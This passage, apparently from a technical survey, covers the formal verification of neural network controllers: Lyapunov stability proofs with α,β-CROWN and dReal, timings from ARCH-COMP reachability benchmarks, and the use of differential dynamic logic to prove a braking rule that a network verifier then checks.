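Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, still trained on counterexamples but found them with projected gradient descent. They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN only after training. In the output-feedback systems, the controller does not receive the full state, so a second network, the observer, estimates it. The estimation errors become additional variables.

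| System | Variables | Verifier | Networks (neurons per layer) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | dReal | V: two tanh layers | 0.6 s |
| Path following | 2 | dReal | V: two tanh layers | 0.2 s |
| Two-link robot, relaxed conditions | 4 | dReal | V: two tanh layers | 458 s |
| Ducted fan, relaxed conditions | 6 | dReal | V: two tanh layers | 51 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | α,β-CROWN | V: 16, 16, 8; controller: 8, 8, 8, 8 | 33 s |
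| Path tracking | 2 | α,β-CROWN | V: 16, 16, 8; controller: 8, 8, 8, 8 | 39 s |
| Pendulum, output feedback | 4 | α,β-CROWN | controller: 8, 8, 8; observer: 8, 8 | 94 s |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | α,β-CROWN | controller: 8, 8 | 1.1 hours |
| Quadrotor, output feedback | 8 | α,β-CROWN | controller: 8, 8; observer: 8, 8 | 8.9 hours |

Chang and colleagues list their times without a unit, so the seconds in the table are an assumption. In the last three rows, V is a quadratic function, not a network.

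dReal's times are shorter on the small systems, but the networks, regions and conditions differ, so the times do not show whether dReal or α,β-CROWN is faster. Yang and colleagues' advance was to verify controllers under much tighter torque limits. Earlier work allowed the pendulum's motor 8.15 times the maximum torque from gravity, while their output-feedback controller was limited to a third of the maximum torque from gravity. They also report the first formal guarantees for neural control with output feedback.

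The only direct comparison is with DITL, a 2023 method that verifies with mixed-integer programming. Both verifiers checked the same trained models.

| System | Variables | α,β-CROWN | DITL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 11.3 s | 7.8 s |
| Path tracking | 2 | 11.7 s | 13.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 129 s | 448 s |
| Vertical take-off aircraft (PVTOL) | 6 | 217 s | 1,935 s |

Most of α,β-CROWN's running time on the pendulum is start-up. The verifier's speed advantage grows with the number of variables and reaches a factor of nine on the aircraft.

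The aircraft result also contains an error that neither verifier could detect. DITL's region was supposed to exclude only states in which every variable is below 0.1 in absolute value, but the code excluded every state in which at least one variable is that small. With six variables between −1 and 1, this leaves 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the region to check. DITL's developers corrected the code, but Yang and colleagues could not train the new version successfully on the aircraft and kept the wrong region for the timing comparison.

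### Stating the condition over a box

Part of the progress came from a better statement of the problem. Earlier methods required V to decrease over a whole box and then took the largest set {V < c} that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues require that every state in the box meets one of two conditions:

- V decreases by a fixed proportion, and the next state is still in the box
- V is at least ρ, so the state lies outside the region whose stability they want to prove

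Their example is a system that multiplies a two-dimensional state by 0.9 at each step. With V = x1² + x2² and a box from −1 to 1 in each direction, the old method certifies only the disc of radius 1, while the new condition certifies the whole box, which has 27% more area.

The change was essential for the quadrotor because, under the old condition, attacks kept finding violations during training and left nothing to verify. But a dReal formula can contain the same restriction, and *Neural Lyapunov Control for Nonlinear Systems with Unstructured Uncertainties* includes V(x) ≤ c in its query, so the new results do not come from the verifier alone.

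*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) extends this approach to other control properties. One is the condition for a control barrier function h, which requires that in every safe state some control input keeps h from falling too fast. This condition puts a "there exists" inside a "for every", which a network verifier cannot normally express. But if the input u enters the dynamics linearly and comes from a polytope, the best choice is always at a corner, so a maximum over the corners can replace the "there exists". When the dynamics are not linear in u, the corners may not suffice. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) extends δ-decisions to formulas with such quantifiers.

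α,β-CROWN has its own difficulty near the target, where V and its change are both 0 and any looseness in the bounds prevents a proof. Li and colleagues' sample code therefore allows an excess of 10⁻⁶ and proves

V(next state) < 0.9·V(state) + 10⁻⁶.

Repeating this step brings V down towards 10⁻⁵ but does not prove that it reaches 0, so the proof establishes convergence only to a small neighbourhood of the target. As with δ-decisions, the user can state the tolerance, but here the tolerance weakens the proven property instead of the counterexample.

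The Lyapunov benchmark in VNN-COMP involves a different compromise. Ladner and colleagues report that its proposers replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. This removes the trigonometric functions, so more tools can read the problem. A proof then covers the approximate model, and extending the proof to the original equations requires a bound on the approximation error.

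### Neural controllers in ARCH-COMP

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for verifiers of continuous and hybrid systems. One category covers neural networks that control physical systems. At each control step, a tool bounds the network's output, encloses the system's possible motion until the next step, and uses the result as the network's new input region. Looseness in either the output bounds or the motion enclosure carries into the next step.

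CORA and NNV both verify closed-loop systems as well as the isolated networks in VNN-COMP. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists them alongside CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists the same tools except NNV, on the same 12 benchmarks. All four tools in the 2026 report compute numerical enclosures, and none is an SMT solver or a theorem prover.

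Control verification tools have also adopted bounding methods from neural network verification. CROWN-Reach, from the α,β-CROWN group, bounds the controller with CROWN or α-CROWN and encloses the system's motion with Flow*'s Taylor models. immrax also uses CROWN. The table shows how many seconds three of the tools took to prove a property in 2026, all on the same hardware.

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
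|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 412 | 135 | not proven |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |

Bound propagation does not dominate here as it does in VNN-COMP. On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach divided the starting region into 1,024 parts and took about 100 times as long as CORA. CROWN-Reach can bound the controller on a GPU, but the Taylor models run on CPUs. The networks are also small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, so a faster way to bound them saves less time.

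Verifying the repeated interaction between a network and its plant can be harder than verifying the network itself. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so the enclosure of reachable states can grow at each of 500 steps. CORA verified this benchmark only with the starting region reduced to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of its volume. Training for robustness makes verification easier, as it does for isolated networks. CORA was about 180 times faster at verifying the navigation controller trained this way than the standard one.

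How a tool models the control loop can also change the verification result. Most of the tools hold the controller's output constant between control steps, while immrax models the controller as responding continuously. The single pendulum violates its specification under the continuous model, although the other three tools proved it safe with the output held constant between steps.

### Where theorem proving still helps

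Theorem proving kept a place in hybrid systems because many models consist of a few equations whose terms have a physical meaning. Consider a car at speed v and distance d from an obstacle. It can brake at rate b, accelerate at rate A and change its choice every T seconds. It can stop in time if v² ≤ 2bd. Accelerating for one more period is therefore safe if

d ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(vT + A·T²/2).

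A theorem prover can establish this rule for every positive b, A and T and for unlimited time, whereas the enclosures in ARCH-COMP cover at most 40 seconds.

A trained network has no comparable structure. No single weight in an ACAS Xu network has a meaning that a person could use in a proof. Even verifying the quadrotor controller, which has two layers of eight neurons, required numerical case splitting rather than a short argument. The reason theorem proving survived in hybrid systems therefore does not apply inside a network.

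The theorem prover can establish the braking rule for the system around the network, and a network verifier can then check that the controller obeys it. At 20 metres per second, with braking b = 5 m/s², maximum acceleration A = 2 m/s² and control interval T = 0.1 s, the controller must brake whenever the obstacle is closer than about 42.8 metres. This condition applies to a single run of the network and contains no differential equations. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies the logic behind KeYmaera X to neural controllers in this way.

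The combined argument is only as reliable as its weaker half. KeYmaera X's small core can check the proof of the braking rule, but it can't check the network verifier's unsat verdict without a certificate, so the argument has to assume that verdict is correct.
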